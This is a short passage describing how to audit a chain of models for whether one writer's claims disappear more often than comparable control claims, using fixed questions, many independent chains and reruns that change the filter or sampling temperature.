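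To audit a chain of models, the auditor should choose the questions before the first round and ask every model the same ones. The questions should cover specific claims that only she made, the broader positions around them, and control claims by other writers that were as common as hers at the start. The auditor needs many independent chains, because a view with no disadvantage can still disappear from one by chance. If her claims disappear more often than the controls across these chains, something in the process is selecting against them. To find the cause, the auditor can then rerun some chains without the filter and others with a higher sampling temperature.
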